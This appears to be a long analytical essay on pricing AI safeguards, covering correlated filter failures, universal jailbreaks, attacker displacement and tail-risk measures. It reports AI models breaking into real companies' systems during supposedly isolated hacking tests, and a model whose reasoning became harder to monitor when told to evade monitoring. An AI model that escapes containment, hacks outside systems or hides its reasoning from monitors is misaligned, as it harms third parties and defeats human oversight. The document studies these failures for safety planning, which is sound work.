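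Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how far the models share mistakes, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss in a series a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a mistake. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can exaggerate how diverse a set of models is, and that an audit has to compare the models' actual failures.

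*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and the paper concludes that polling several models doesn't help. But an attack has to get past every filter in a series, so the relevant figure for safeguards is the 98.4% of questions that at least one model got right. By that measure, adding the other 14 models removed about 83% of the best model's errors, even though the models' errors were correlated. Some of those right answers were presumably lucky guesses, and a company that blocked every request flagged by any of 15 filters would turn away many honest customers.

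### Four developers and one contractor

Dependence can also come from a shared supplier. Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The tests were supposed to take place in simulated networks, and a contractor called Irregular had built the environment in each case.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed first, on July 30. OpenAI followed on August 4. A day later Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given one of its models internet access, as Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google came last. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that it confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that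 Irregular then attributed all four developers' breaches to the same issue. (OpenAI (2026) treats its case as separate from its models' better-known break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.)

An analyst who counted these as four independent failures would misjudge how often containment fails and badly underestimate how often it fails at all four developers at once. If each developer had a 5% yearly chance of such a breach and the chances were independent, all four would have one in the same year about once in 160,000 years. If the whole 5% came from the contractor they share, this would happen once every 20 years.

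Anthropic's false belief that its cybersecurity tests were isolated from the internet weakened several safeguards at once. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its public models, because the isolation was supposed to make that safe. The company also told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise and was less cautious. One of the three Claude models involved still worked out that its target was real and stopped.

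It's less clear how broad the shared cause was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, where a made-up company's name matched a real web address. Anthropic describes three incidents in different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. The difference affects what risks a company should expect in future, because changing a name fixes one scenario, while a faulty network setting could expose many. The two accounts agree on how rare the breaches were. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained about Irregular's account that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

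### A simulation that draws every barrier separately

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median answer is 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. That range is very narrow for such a question, given that one set of expert estimates the preprint cites runs from 10% to 80%.

The model covers six threats, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, each with its own probability of failing. For rapid self-improvement, the starting probability is 15%, and the barriers are containment (which fails 60% of the time), limits on computing power (40%) and techniques for keeping the AI's aims in line with people's (45%). Multiplying the four numbers gives 1.6%. The model does the same for the other threats and adds up the results.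 The simulation draws each input from a range around its central value.

The preprint states that it treats barriers as independent. It also draws the inputs separately. The same alignment techniques appear as a barrier against three of the six threats, but each appearance has its own input, so the techniques can work well against one threat and badly against another in the same simulated future.

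The preprint's range is narrow mostly because its 23 inputs are drawn separately, so some come out high and others low, and the errors largely cancel. A rough calculation from the preprint's published ranges gives about 11% to 15% for separate draws, slightly wider than the range the preprint reports. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the 90% range would run from 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide as the published one. The preprint's own sensitivity analysis also found a large effect, with the answer going from 8.2% to 17.9% when just the six starting probabilities were moved together.

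Narrow input ranges account for some of the rest. Each barrier's failure rate can vary by only ten percentage points either side of its central value, and according to the preprint's notes, for many barriers no source gave this range directly.

If barriers tended to fail together, the central estimate would change as well as the range. Computing limits fail 40% of the time, so if failures overlapped as much as the individual rates allow, all three barriers against self-improvement could fail together 40% of the time, instead of the 11% that multiplication gives. The same assumption for every threat raises the total to about 38%. This is an extreme case rather than an estimate, but it is far outside a range that is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The preprint presents the narrow range as a sign of robustness, but its caveat that correlated failures might make the estimate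 too low seems more important.

### Whether different safeguards still add protection

A defender of layered safeguards can accept all of this and still buy more of them, because C prevents some loss unless b is 1. Even in the example with two worlds, C removes 17% of the remaining severe loss, which would justify paying $3m a year for it but not $8m.

Safeguards with different weaknesses can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half of all attempts are disguised as fiction and half as technical questions. The existing filter misses 19% of the fiction and 1% of the technical questions, while C misses 1% of the fiction and 19% of the technical questions. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail on only 0.19% of attempts, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their failures were independent, and C returns 145%. Ghanem credits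 Littlewood and Miller with showing that this is possible for software when developers deliberately use different methods. This takes deliberate effort, though. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

According to Ghanem, switching to another vendor's model isn't enough to make two safeguards independent, because vendors train on much of the same public text. Tools that use fixed rules or mathematical proof differ more, but only for the kinds of flaw they cover. A human reviewer can also add independence, but less if they read the machine's verdict first. For the company, this suggests comparing C with a safeguard that doesn't judge wording, such as customer identity checks or a limit on requests per customer.

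Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the difference, which adapts easily to two filters:

**coincident-failure ratio = observed joint failure rate ÷ product of the separate failure rates**

A ratio of 1 means the safeguards fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means each is more likely to work when the other fails. In the two-world example, the ratio is 8.3.

The company can get most of what it needs more cheaply by running C on attempts that have already got past the existing filter. If it collects 30 such attempts, C should miss about three of them if the filters are independent, 16 if b is 0.5, and 25 if the two-world example is right. Even a small test can distinguish these outcomes. A filter that stops 40% of such attempts on average, just enough to break even, would have about a 2% chance of stopping 18 or more of the 30, assuming the attempts are independent of one another.

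*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. If a test mixes very easy attempts with very hard ones, even unrelated filters will tend to fail together on the hard ones. Why the filters fail together doesn't affect the return on control, since the company loses the same $2bn whether they share a flaw or the attack was brilliant. However, a test set with too few hard attempts will make C look better than it is.

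A test on known attacks also can't show which of the two worlds the company is in. To find out, the company needs attacks that neither filter's developers had in mind. Whenever someone finds a new way past the existing filter, the company can try it on C before anyone updates C. Each discovery gives one fair trial, and a few years of these trials would be better evidence than a large test set. Real attackers also look for approaches that beat both filters at once, so a red team should earn its bonus only when it gets past both.

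## Safeguards whose effect changes after deployment

Simulations usually assume that a safeguard stays equally effective throughout the simulated year. This assumption can be wrong because people may learn to get around the safeguard or move their attempts to another target or another company's model. The AI that the safeguard protects may also become more capable, and the company may become less careful because it feels protected.

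### People learn to get round it

Far more people probe a safeguard after release than during testing. Clymer and colleagues point out that attackers don't have to find a way past it themselves, because they can copy a method someone else has published.

Suppose that the monitor in the worked example, safeguard B, starts the year preventing 25% of the severe events that the filter misses, and that its effect halves every six months. By December it prevents only about 6%. If a safeguard's effect halves n times in a year, its average over the year is:

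**average effect = initial effect × (1 − 0.5^n) ÷ (0.693 × n)**

0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With n = 2, the average is 54% of the initial effect, so B saves $2.7m instead of $5m and no longer covers its $3m cost.

| B's effect halves every | Average effect, as a share of the initial one | Yearly saving | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% | $1.7m | −44% |
| 6 months | 54% | $2.7m | −10% |
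| 12 months | 72% | $3.6m | 20% |
| 24 months | 85% | $4.2m | 41% |
| Never | 100% | $5m | 67% |

If B's effect takes a little over seven months to halve, B breaks even. A test before release can't measure how long that takes, so the company has to repeat the test after people have had a chance to attack the real system.

Without an update, B would start its second year at a quarter of its original strength and save about $0.7m that year, so renewing it would be a much worse purchase. If the supplier could restore B to full strength every three months, B would save $4.2m a year, so the updates would be worth up to $1.5m a year to a company that already had B.

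### Sudden failure and the speed of repair

A safeguard can also fail all at once. The usual fear is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for any forbidden question.

Clymer and colleagues simulate attackers who start work at random times and safeguards that stop working completely at a chosen moment. Averaged over many runs, the yearly rate of harm is steady before the failure, then climbs and levels off at a higher rate. In their example, the rate takes three months to exceed the level that the developer considers acceptable. They assume that the developer will fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before the rate reaches that level. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on example parameters, so neither is evidence about a real system.

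The failure can still cause losses below a threshold. We can estimate them for the company in the worked example, whose filter prevents $180m of harm a year by making ten attackers progress four times more slowly. Suppose that the filter fails completely, attackers keep the progress they make during the failure, and no new attackers appear.

| Time until repair | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|
| One week | $1.9m |
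| One month | $12m |
| Three months | $42m |

A month-long filter failure lasts about four times as long as a week-long one but causes about six times the loss. During a short failure, most attackers don't get far enough to have any chance of success. Even a one-week failure causes some loss because two of the ten attackers keep trying for 40 weeks, so one or two such attackers are usually partway through an attempt when the filter fails.

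If the filter fails like this once a year, cutting the repair time from a month to a week saves about $10m a year. An analyst who simulates only how often the filter works will miss this part of its value. Repair time includes the time taken to notice the failure. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps its red team working after release, pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, buys cheap ones on the black market and retrains its filters every 24 hours. A company could value any of these as a separate safeguard by running the simulation with a shorter repair time.

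The assumption that a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers is doubtful, since news of a working method might tempt more people to try. In the worked example, a new attacker would need more than four weeks with the unprotected model to have any chance of success, so a quick repair would also prevent most of the harm from newcomers. It would not do so if a few days' access were enough to cause great damage, a problem that Clymer and colleagues leave open.

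### Attackers who go elsewhere

Attackers who meet a working defence usually move on to another target or try another method, according to *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019). They may persist if they want to harm a particular victim. Most people who want to misuse an AI model presumably don't care whose model it is.

Suppose that half the attackers whom B stops switch to another company's model and do just as well there. The company that bought B still saves $5m, because the attacks no longer involve its product. Society saves only $2.5m, which is less than B costs. If the other model is so poorly protected that the attackers are twice as likely to succeed with it, society saves nothing at all. (Whether the company should count losses that fall on others is a separate question from how large they are.)

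No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people blocked by one AI model switch to another. A company could get some idea by letting its red team use any public model. If the testers finish the task almost as quickly after the company deploys B, then B mostly moves misuse to other models.

Attackers can also change methods within one company's system. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two members of the Federal Reserve's staff, model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that the defender watches and one that it can't watch. The attacker's best choice is:

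**share of effort on the unwatched route = 1 ÷ (1 + (w ÷ u)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)))**

Here w and u measure how effective effort is on the watched and unwatched routes, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The lower α is, the faster extra effort on one route becomes less effective.

If α = 0.5 and both routes initially offer the same payoff, the attacker splits the effort evenly. A monitor then halves the payoff on the watched route. If the attacker kept the even split, the total payoff would fall by 25%. But the attacker puts 80% of the effort into the unwatched route, where the payoff rises by 26%, and the total falls by 21%. The monitor still helps, though by less than a test with a fixed set of attacks would suggest.

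With these figures, total harm rises if an attack on the unwatched route does more than about 2.6 times as much damage as one on the watched route, for the same payoff to the attacker. Nagaraj and Lee expect this kind of result because they place irreversible harm on the route that monitoring can't cover. They have no data on real attackers, and the argument assumes that an attacker's total effort is fixed. An attacker who gives up when the watched route gets harder won't put the spare effort into the other one.

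### Modelling the attacker's choice

The usual simulation takes the number of attacks as given. Adversarial risk analysis, the method in Rios Insua and colleagues' paper, works it out from what the attacker stands to gain and lose. The analyst follows four steps for each set of safeguards:

1. List the attacks that the attacker could choose, including no attack.
2. Draw a possible attacker at random, with particular aims, beliefs and willingness to take risks, because the defender doesn't know the real ones.
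3. Find the attack that this attacker would prefer, given the safeguards.
4. Repeat many times, and use the share of draws in which each attack comes out best as its probability.

The company can then use those probabilities in its ordinary loss simulation.

A simplified version for safeguard B shows what this can add. Ten people a year attack the company's model, each with a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter and causing a severe event. If an attempt costs them $10,000 in time and equipment, it's worthwhile on average only when success would bring them more than $10m, perhaps as a ransom. B lowers the chance of success to 0.075%, which raises that threshold to $13.3m.

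If the prizes that would-be attackers expect are spread evenly between zero and $40m, B discourages a ninth of these attackers. Severe events then fall by a third instead of a quarter, and B saves $6.7m, a return of 122%. If the prizes go up to $14m, B discourages five-sixths of the attackers and saves $17.5m, a return of 483%. The company would have no obvious way to tell which range is right.

Rios Insua and colleagues apply the full method to a simplified version of a real case, a Spanish document-management firm with 60 employees. Its only competitor may try to take its website offline by flooding it with traffic, in the hope of winning its customers. The competitor can launch up to 30 attacks in a year. Each costs €792 and carries a 0.2% chance of detection, which would cost the competitor about €2.4m. The firm can buy protection that absorbs a certain amount of traffic, measured in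 gigabits per second. The averages below come from the paper's published probabilities, and the share of attacks that get through comes from its assumption about their strength:

| Protection | Cost | Attacks launched, on average | Share that get through | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 27.8 | 100% | 27.8 |
| 2 gigabits | €2,400 | 27.8 | 95% | 26 |
| 5 gigabits | €3,600 | 26.6 | 44% | 12 |
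| 10 gigabits | €4,800 | 21.3 | 3% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 gigabits | €12,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Only the most expensive protection deters the competitor completely, and the three best combinations of safeguards and insurance all include it. But nearly all of the benefit comes from blocking attacks rather than deterring them. With 10 gigabits of protection, the firm suffers 0.6 successful attacks if the competitor can respond to the protection, and 0.8 if the number of attacks is fixed at 27.8.

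It's also odd that the competitor keeps attacking a firm with 10 gigabits of protection. On the paper's central figures, each attack would bring in about €1,200 on average and cost about €5,700, mostly because of the risk of detection. A competitor who cared only about average profit would not attack. The 21 attacks seem to come from Rios Insua and colleagues' assumption that the competitor enjoys taking risks. Without that assumption, the €4,800 protection might deter the competitor as effectively as the €12,000 protection does.

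The main objection to the method is that it replaces one uncertain number, the rate of attack, with several others that may be harder to estimate. Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge that many of their inputs are pure judgement and that the analysis takes more work, but they think it is worthwhile when the stakes are high, as with critical infrastructure. Another option is to ask experts how many attacks they would expect with and without the safeguard, allowing for attackers' reactions. That is much quicker, but it makes it harder to find out why two experts disagree.

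For most AI safeguards, it seems reasonable to start with a fixed attack rate and model the attacker's choice only if a plausible reaction would change the decision. Safeguard B is worth buying at the fixed rate, and deterrence only strengthens the case for it. For a safeguard with a return just below zero, modeling the attacker's choice could change the decision.

### The AI becomes more capable

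A safeguard can weaken without anyone attacking it when the company replaces the model it applies to. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and look for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model will do.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessors. The model's documentation, quoted by The Stack, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what Astra can do when instructed than about what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than the previous model to break security and safety rules. Financial Express' *AI can explain how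 it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks better, and that OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

The trend may continue. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports on two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Stronger underlying models were better at reasoning without writing it out. Training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers concluded that monitoring will become harder as models grow more intelligent, although they call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works.

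A new model can also change how much harm there is to prevent. Suppose that the worked company launches one halfway through the year, and that B prevents only 10% of the remaining severe events on the new model instead of 25%:

| Model in the second half of the year | B saves | Return | Severe loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old one | $5m | 67% | $15m |
| A new one with twice the rate of severe events | $4.5m | 50% | $25.5m |
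| A new one with half the rate of severe events | $3m | 0% | $12m |

B's return falls only slightly with the more dangerous model, while the remaining loss rises by 70%. With the safer model, B only breaks even, although the company is better off than before. A company that tracked only B's return would misjudge its safety in both cases. It should retest B whenever it changes the model, and use a separate range for B's effectiveness with each model in the outer loop of the simulation.

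Nagaraj and Lee argue that removing a dangerous ability gives longer-lasting protection than monitoring for its misuse. A defender has to keep improving a monitor as attackers become more capable. For example, if the cost of keeping B at 25% grew by half each year, it would be $6.75m by the third year, more than B saves unless the losses had grown too. But an attacker can't misuse a payment system through an AI that isn't connected to it. The argument is strongest when the company removes the ability completely. Nagaraj and Lee accept that partial limits need rebuilding as attackers improve, and a capable AI may find another way to do the same thing.

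### The company relaxes

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. Because it has B, the company might launch products sooner or spend less on updating its original filter.

A small drop in the filter's effectiveness would cancel B's benefit. If it falls from 90% to 88.7%, B no longer covers its cost. At 86.7%, B makes no difference to the company's losses, and at 85%, the expected severe loss is $22.5m, compared with $20m before the company bought B.

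Anthropic ran its hacking tests without the usual filters because it trusted the tests' isolation from the internet, which shows how confidence in one safeguard can weaken others. Relaxing the others can still be sensible when the new safeguard works, and the savings count in its favour. If the company cut $1m a year from the filter's budget after buying B, the analyst should credit B with that $1m and subtract any extra losses.

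The analyst can include this effect in the simulation by lowering the filter's effectiveness in the run with B. The size of the reduction will be a guess at first. The company can replace that guess with an estimate based on evidence by running the same tests on the filter before it buys B and again a year later, and comparing the results with how much staff time the filter received.

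## Measuring the benefit by average loss or by tail loss

Return on control uses only the average loss across the simulated years, and by that measure the company in the worked example should prefer safeguard A to safeguard B. A costs $0.5m a year, lowers the share of years with a $5m incident from 40% to 10%, and returns 200%. B costs $3m a year, lowers the share of years with a $2bn event from 1% to 0.75%, and returns 67%.

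A company that worries more about its worst years could summarise the same simulation in other ways:

| Measure | Baseline | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $22m | $20.5m | $17m |
| Chance of losing over $1bn | 1% | 1% | 0.75% |
| 95% value at risk (VaR) | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $404.4m | $404.1m | $304.6m |

### Where the four figures come from

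The expected loss calculated earlier suits a company that can survive a bad year, because over enough years its average yearly loss will approach the expected loss. That could take a very long time if severe events happen once a century.

Only severe events cost more than $1bn, so the chance of losing more than $1bn is the share of years with a severe event. B lowers it by a quarter and A doesn't change it. This measure suits a company that would fail at a definite level of loss, such as one whose cash and insurance would run out at $1bn. But the choice of threshold can matter a lot. The emergency shutdown procedure from the earlier example halves the cost of a severe event to exactly $1bn, so it seems to achieve nothing if the threshold is $0.9bn and to remove the risk entirely if the threshold is $1.1bn.

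The company loses nothing in 59.4% of years and $5m or less in 99% of years, so its 95% VaR, the smallest amount that its losses don't exceed in 95% of years, is $5m. With A, it loses nothing in 89.1% of years and $5m or less in 99%. With B, the figures are about 59.6% and 99.25%. The VaR is still $5m with either safeguard because severe events are too rare to affect it.

At the 99.1% level, B would cut VaR from $2bn to $5m, as if it had removed the whole danger. At 99.5%, VaR would be $2bn with or without B. A company could reasonably use VaR to decide how much cash to keep for a bad but unexceptional year, but VaR is a poor way to judge a safeguard against rare disasters.

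To find the 95% CVaR, an analyst with 10,000 simulated years can sort them by loss and average the worst 500. In the baseline, about 100 of those have a severe event. They cost $2,002m on average, because 40% of them also have an ordinary incident. The other 400 have only an ordinary incident:

**95% CVaR = (100 × $2,002m + 400 × $5m) ÷ 500 = $404.4m**

With B, there are 75 severe years and 425 ordinary ones, and CVaR falls by $100m. With A, there are still 100 severe years, but only a tenth of them also have an ordinary incident. The average cost of a severe year falls to $2,000.5m, which lowers CVaR by $0.3m.

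A common shortcut is to average every loss at or above VaR. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that this works when the distribution of losses has no jump at that point. The company's distribution does have one, because so many years cost exactly $5m. The shortcut would average all the years with any loss and give $54m. Their general definition averages VaR over every level from 95% to 100%. With α as the share of worst years:

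**CVaR = (1 ÷ α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1**

For this company, VaR(u) is $5m up to the 99% level, $2bn from there to 99.6%, and $2.005bn above that, which again gives $404.4m.

The $100m reduction in CVaR and the $5m saving measure the same benefit over different sets of years, so they shouldn't be added together. Chapman and colleagues note that CVaR over all outcomes equals the expected value. B's $5m saving falls almost entirely in the worst twentieth of years, so its average over those years is about twenty times as large. Dividing $100m by B's $3m cost would overstate the return, at more than 3,000%, because the company pays for B every year and the $100m is an average over only the worst years. CVaR suits a company that has decided to focus on its worst years and wants to account for the size of losses as well as their frequency.

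### Paying more than the expected saving

If the company considers only expected loss, it should pay at most $5m a year for B. *Value of Risk Reduction* (Venter and Underwood, 2012), a study note for actuaries, explains why a company might sensibly pay more.

Venter and Underwood begin with an argument, from Modigliani and Miller's work in 1958, that a company shouldn't spend money on reducing a risk that affects only that company. Investors who own shares in many companies can ignore such a risk because the losses average out across their holdings. Venter and Underwood object that this assumes a company in trouble can raise unlimited new money at no extra cost. In practice, it may have to sell shares at a discount and assets at low prices while its customers leave.

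Ruin also ends a company's future earnings. Venter and Underwood value a company by adding up its expected earnings for as long as it survives. Their formula simplifies to:

**value = E × (1 − d) ÷ (r + d)**

E is expected yearly earnings, d is the yearly chance of ruin and r is the interest rate. Suppose the company in the worked example earns $300m a year, the interest rate is 5%, and any severe event would close the company for good. The company is then worth $4.95bn. Buying B lowers its earnings to $297m and its chance of ruin to 0.75%, which raises its value by $176m. Buying A raises earnings by $1m after its cost but doesn't change the chance of ruin, so it raises the company's value by only $16.5m. When costs and benefits are both valued over the company's life, B returns about 340% and A still returns 200%.

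Tail losses also matter to a company that keeps capital in reserve for bad years, because investors expect a return on that capital. Suppose the company holds a reserve equal to its 95% CVaR and pays 10% a year for it. B lets the company hold $100m less. This saves $10m a year in addition to the $5m and raises B's return to 400%, while A's return rises only to 206%. B ranks above A whenever capital costs more than about 4% a year.

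The result can depend on how the company sets its reserve. Venter and Underwood simulate an earthquake insurer that pays a net $49.9m a year for reinsurance, which is insurance bought by insurers. If the insurer's reserve is twice its one-in-250-year VaR, the reinsurance is worth buying because it saves $86.3m a year in capital costs. It saves only $37.9m, less than its net cost, if the reserve is the CVaR of the worst 1% of years. A cheaper policy, with a net cost of $32.6m, is worth buying under both rules.

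One objection is that any extra weight on the tail is a value judgement. The company must also choose the CVaR level, which Venter and Underwood call arbitrary. B lowers the 90% CVaR by about $50m and the 99% CVaR by about $500m. With capital costing 10% a year, B's extra yearly saving could be $5m or $50m, and the company can't determine from the simulation which figure to use.

Part of the tail weight can stand for costs that a company can estimate, such as higher interest rates or lost customers. An analyst who can estimate these should add them to the simulated losses and not count them again in the tail weight. Relying on expected loss alone is also a value judgement, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $2bn as no worse than a certain loss of $20m.

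### When the worst loss has no clear limit

The worked company's severe events always cost $2bn, but the cost of real disasters varies. For some kinds of loss, the chance of exceeding a large amount x follows a power law:

**chance that a year's loss exceeds x = q × (m ÷ x)^a**

Here q is the yearly chance of a severe event and m is the smallest loss such an event can cause. The exponent a sets how quickly larger losses become rarer, so a lower a means a heavier tail. If a is 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, and if a is 2, it is a quarter as likely.

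Analysts often describe rare losses by their return period. The 1,000-year loss, for example, is the amount that losses exceed once in 1,000 years on average. A safeguard that halves the frequency of severe events halves q. Setting the old and new chances equal shows how far the loss at a given return period falls:

**new loss = old loss × (1/2)^(1 ÷ a)**

When a is 1, the loss halves. When a is 2, it falls by only 29%. A safeguard that halves the damage from each event instead, as the shutdown procedure does, halves the loss at every return period whatever the value of a:

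| a | Halving frequency cuts the loss at a given return period by | Halving frequency cuts the chance of exceeding a given loss by | Halving damage cuts that chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 21% | 50% | 88% |

Preventing events is therefore more effective than limiting their damage for the heaviest tails, but less effective when a is above 1. Either safeguard would halve expected loss, so that measure doesn't show the difference.

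When a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, so it cannot be halved. If a is 1, losses between $1bn and $2bn contribute as much to the average as losses between $2bn and $4bn, and as much as losses between $4bn and $8bn. If losses have no upper limit, these equal contributions add up to an infinite average.

A simulation always produces a finite average, so it can hide the problem. Suppose that severe events cost at least $200m, that a is 1, and that the analyst counts any loss above a chosen cap as equal to the cap:

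| Cap | Average cost of a severe event | B saves | Return on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $1.12bn | $2.8m | −7% |
| $200bn | $1.58bn | $4.0m | 32% |
| $2tn | $2.04bn | $5.1m | 70% |

Leaving out the cap doesn't avoid the choice, because the number of simulated years then has a similar effect. In 10,000 years there are about 100 severe events, and the largest will typically cost tens of billions of dollars. In a million years there are about 10,000, and the largest will typically cost trillions. The longer simulation will usually produce a higher average, and the average won't converge however long the simulation runs.

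Even a finite average can depend mostly on losses that a simulation rarely produces. If a is 1.1, severe events cost $2.2bn on average, but 57% of that comes from the part of each loss that exceeds $20bn.

Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, study how to choose between options with heavy-tailed losses, such as self-driving systems that might cause catastrophic accidents. They warn that standard estimates of VaR and CVaR become unreliable far into the tail, because so few simulated losses are that large. They also prove that, far enough into the tail, the option with the highest tail index (the lightest tail) is the best by tail probability, VaR and CVaR.

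For the company in the worked example, a safeguard that raised a from 1 to 1.5, perhaps by stopping damage from spreading, would do more than halving the frequency of severe events, but only for losses above $800m. The theorem doesn't help the company choose between A and B because neither changes a.

### Weitzman's argument and a reply

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that heavy tails can undermine cost-benefit analysis. If the growth of society's consumption followed a bell curve of known width, terrible outcomes would be rare enough for the usual calculations to work. But economists have to estimate the width from limited data. Allowing for the chance that the true curve is wider gives the distribution a heavy tail, however much data they have.

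People also value an extra dollar more as they become poorer, and in many economic models that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Far enough into the tail, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, so society should apparently give up almost anything today to secure that dollar. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

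He avoided the infinity by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption. That level depends on λ, the value that society places on its own survival, as a multiple of its consumption. With a typical assumption about how much people dislike risk, his equations give the share of consumption that society would give up to remove a catastrophe with probability q:

**share given up = λq ÷ (1 + λq)**

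In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, so society would give up 83% of its consumption. The share would be 33% if λ were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000. Nobody knows λ to within a factor of ten, so Weitzman's objection still holds once the infinity is removed. He wanted to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but he thought a Monte Carlo simulation had to reach very deep into the tail to be credible. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen catastrophes that might be as bad as extreme climate change, although he considered climate change the most worrying.

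Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy or people are very averse to risk. He also thought the assumption about extreme poverty unrealistic. In the model, society would pay $10tn to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, whereas real societies tolerate very small risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

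His most useful point for choosing safeguards is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes are the same under every policy and shouldn't affect the choice. Suppose B prevents a quarter of severe events that cost less than $20bn and none of the larger ones. With a = 1, B saves $2.3m a year, however large the worst losses might be.

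This reply doesn't help if B also prevents a quarter of the largest events, because its saving then depends on the cap. Nordhaus suggests moving the cut-off further into the tail and checking whether the best decision keeps changing. In the example above, B's return keeps rising by about 38 percentage points each time the cap grows tenfold, but the decision settles because B is worth its cost at any cap above about $30bn. A's return of 200% also stays higher than B's unless the cap is nearly $5 quadrillion, which is more than all the wealth in the world. In a later version of his argument, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

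### Whose losses count

Weitzman accepted that his problem disappears when someone's possible losses have a known limit. A company's losses have such a limit because it can't pay out more than it has. Under limited liability, its owners can lose their investment but don't have to pay its remaining debts. If a severe event costs $2bn and the company has only $500m, the other $1.5bn falls on hospitals, patients, lenders and insurers.

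B lowers the chance of a severe event by 0.25 percentage points a year, so its return depends on how much of the loss the analyst counts:

| Loss counted for each severe event | B saves | Return on B |
|---|---|---|
| $500m, the most the company can lose | $1.25m | −58% |
| $1.2bn | $3m | 0% |
| $2bn, as in the worked example | $5m | 67% |
| $3.6bn | $9m | 200% |
| $20bn, if society's losses were that large | $50m | 1,567% |

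Safeguard A returns 200% in every row because the company can pay for ordinary incidents in full. A company that counts only its own losses would buy A and reject B, while a government that counts $20bn in losses would strongly prefer B, even if they agreed on every probability and on how well each safeguard works.

The same limit reduces what the company gains from the safeguards it already has. Its filter saves $180m a year, counting the full $2bn loss. If the company can lose only $500m, its share of that saving is $45m a year, and it would have no financial reason to pay more than that for the filter.

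A company in financial trouble has even less reason to buy B. If earlier losses had left it with only $100m, B would save its owners $0.25m a year, a return of −92%. Venter and Underwood describe a similar effect on investment, where shareholders of a distressed company may choose gambles over safer investments because most of the benefit from the safer ones would go to its lenders.

Limited liability matters less for a company with a valuable future. In the earlier example of ruin, a severe event would destroy the company's entire value of $4.95bn, so its owners had more to lose than the $2bn of damage. They would still undervalue B if society stood to lose $20bn.

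### How much a whole society might spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) counts the losses of everyone alive rather than those of one company. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10m. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. Jones then asks how far spending could reduce the risk.

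He splits that uncertain effectiveness into two parts. One is φ, the share of the risk that any amount of spending could remove. The other is ξ, the fraction of this removable risk that a full year of GDP would eliminate. If δ₀ is the risk with no spending and g is total spending, measured in years of GDP, his model becomes:

**remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^g]**

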